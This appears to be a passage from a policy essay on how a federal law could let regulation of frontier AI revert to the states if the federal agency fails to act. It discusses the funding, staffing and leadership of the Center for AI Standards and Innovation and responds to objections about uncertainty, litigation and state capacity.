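The agency should have to prove that it has acted, because outsiders may not be able to tell. In June 2026 the administration stopped the federal testing center from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If preemption depended on a secret report, states would struggle to show that the agency hadn't written it. The law could require the agency to publish a list of completed reviews by the deadline, omitting sensitive details, and treat a missing list as a failure to act.

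### What applies after a failure

State law is the obvious fallback because it already exists, but Congress could also write a fallback into the federal act. The drafting would be fairly easy because the June House draft, Bullock notes, took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law. A bill could apply similar duties nationwide from the day of enactment, which would give developers one national standard and leave no gap even if the bill preempted state law immediately.

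This default should stay in force as a minimum after the agency issues its own rules. The agency could then add to the statutory duties but not reduce them, so an empty rule would change nothing. However, a fixed list of duties can become outdated. One written in 2027 might omit an important risk in 2029, and Congress would have to add the missing duty if the agency did not.

Someone would still have to enforce the default. Under the FRONTIER Act, violating the transparency and reporting duties could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, but state attorneys general could sue only after opting in under federal rules that might never be written. A default meant to work without the agency should let them sue from the first day, though Congress cannot require them to.

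The law must also specify what happens if the agency finishes late. Federal rulemakings with a statutory deadline have averaged roughly 410 days, which would put the final rule in mid-February 2028. With lapsing preemption, developers would have no rules for six months, state rules for the next seven and a half months, and then federal rules. With delayed preemption, they would switch only once, from state to federal rules.

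Preemption should begin on the day developers have to comply with the new federal rule, not the day the agency publishes it. Otherwise state law would stop applying before the federal duties began, as would happen in the FRONTIER Act's first year. Congress could also require at least 180 days' notice before preemption begins or resumes, to help companies and state offices prepare. The FRONTIER Act already requires this much notice before the Under Secretary can change which developers it covers.

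The words "in force" also matter. If preemption required only that the agency had issued a rule, states could remain barred from regulating even after a new administration repealed the rule or a court struck it down.

### Who would do the work

The federal office with the most relevant experience is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models under voluntary agreements and has no legal authority over developers. The FRONTIER Act would give the rulemaking to a new Under Secretary, who would presumably rely heavily on the center's staff. But the bill authorizes no money for that work, and its one fee on developers covers only the cost of registering them.

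The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. IFP, a think tank whose full name is the Institute for Progress, puts its total funding at about $15 million after adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 technical employees and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing power or support staff. (These are upper limits and not a count of the center's employees.)

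UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports having more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the American center. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The two funding comparisons are compatible because Transformer counts the loan and ABC News does not.

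IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a limited version. Neither estimate covers writing binding rules or licensing verifiers, so a regulator with those powers would need more. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A bill from Obernolte would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this amount insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment he then withdrew. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

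The center has had unstable leadership as well as money problems. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. ABC News reported in November that his replacement had resigned after a few months and the center still had no permanent leader. The administration was also planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. ABC News reported that some people argue closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. But a center that answers to the president's staff would find it harder to write rules the president did not want.

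Much less public information is available about the state offices. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services and leaves lawsuits to its attorney general. New York's law gives some rulemaking power to the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The Illinois law grants no explicit rulemaking power. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Emerging Technology* that states are taking on AI laws without the expertise typical of federal agencies and large companies, and that most have only begun to plan how to get it.

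Bullock argues that only the federal government can realistically handle the most complex AI regulation, and that building the expertise takes longer than a few months. That is a good reason to start hiring now, but it also means the agency could miss a 180-day deadline because Congress underfunded it, even if its staff worked hard. Delayed preemption handles this best because the agency can take longer without leaving a gap in regulation. Under lapsing preemption, each month added to the deadline is another month in which nobody regulates.

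### Objections

Companies would dislike not knowing which government will regulate them next year. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office promotes the FRONTIER Act partly as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road". A reverting grant makes clear rules harder to provide, especially if power can move back and forth, but the disruption need not be large. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state frontier laws as substantially identical, and the federal proposals resemble them, so a developer could keep much of the same framework when the regulator changed. A national statutory default would reduce the uncertainty further.

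This worry is strongest for future state laws. If preemption lapsed, a state could pass a law much stricter than California's current one, and developers might face it within months. Congress could limit the fallback to state laws already in force on a given date, but states would then be unable to respond to new risks when the federal agency had stopped working. A notice period for new state laws seems a better compromise.

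Lawyers would also argue about whether the agency had acted if, for example, it issued an interim rule or finished two rules out of three. The failure-to-act clauses for telephone companies and power lines both produced such lawsuits. Clear definitions can prevent many of these disputes. The law could count an interim rule as action for only one year, for example, and judge each subject separately. For the remaining disputes, Congress could copy the FRONTIER Act's procedure for emergency orders, which gives one federal trial court in Washington ten days to set a schedule. Judges should not have to evaluate the quality of the agency's work. As a result, some mediocre regulation would count as action, and critics would have to challenge it in ordinary lawsuits.

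A state without technical staff might regain power it cannot use. This is a serious objection to making states evaluate models themselves, but a modest fallback would require only simpler work, such as receiving incident reports. Outside auditors paid by developers could do some of the harder work. None of this would replace a capable federal regulator, and a state office that received an alarming report might have nobody who understood it. Congress could give states grants for hiring or let them call on federal experts, although those experts might be unavailable for the same reasons the agency failed.

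State offices could also lose their expertise during two or three years of preemption. Delayed preemption would postpone that loss, since states would keep enforcing their own laws until the federal rules arrived. After that, they would need some continuing role to maintain their expertise. Sending developers' incident reports to state attorneys general automatically, without the FRONTIER Act's opt-in, would give a few state lawyers a reason to keep up with the subject and help them notice sooner if the federal agency stopped enforcing its rules.

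AI may move too fast for any of these deadlines. Between April and July 2026, federal officials had to respond to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, all in less than 180 days. A shorter deadline would help a little, but an agency with a few dozen experts would probably write worse rules in 60 days than in 180. An imminent danger needs a separate emergency power, such as the one in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. A reverting grant deals with slower failures, in which an agency misses one deadline after another. It can still protect the public during a fast-moving period if the fallback duties apply from the first day instead of after a deadline expires.
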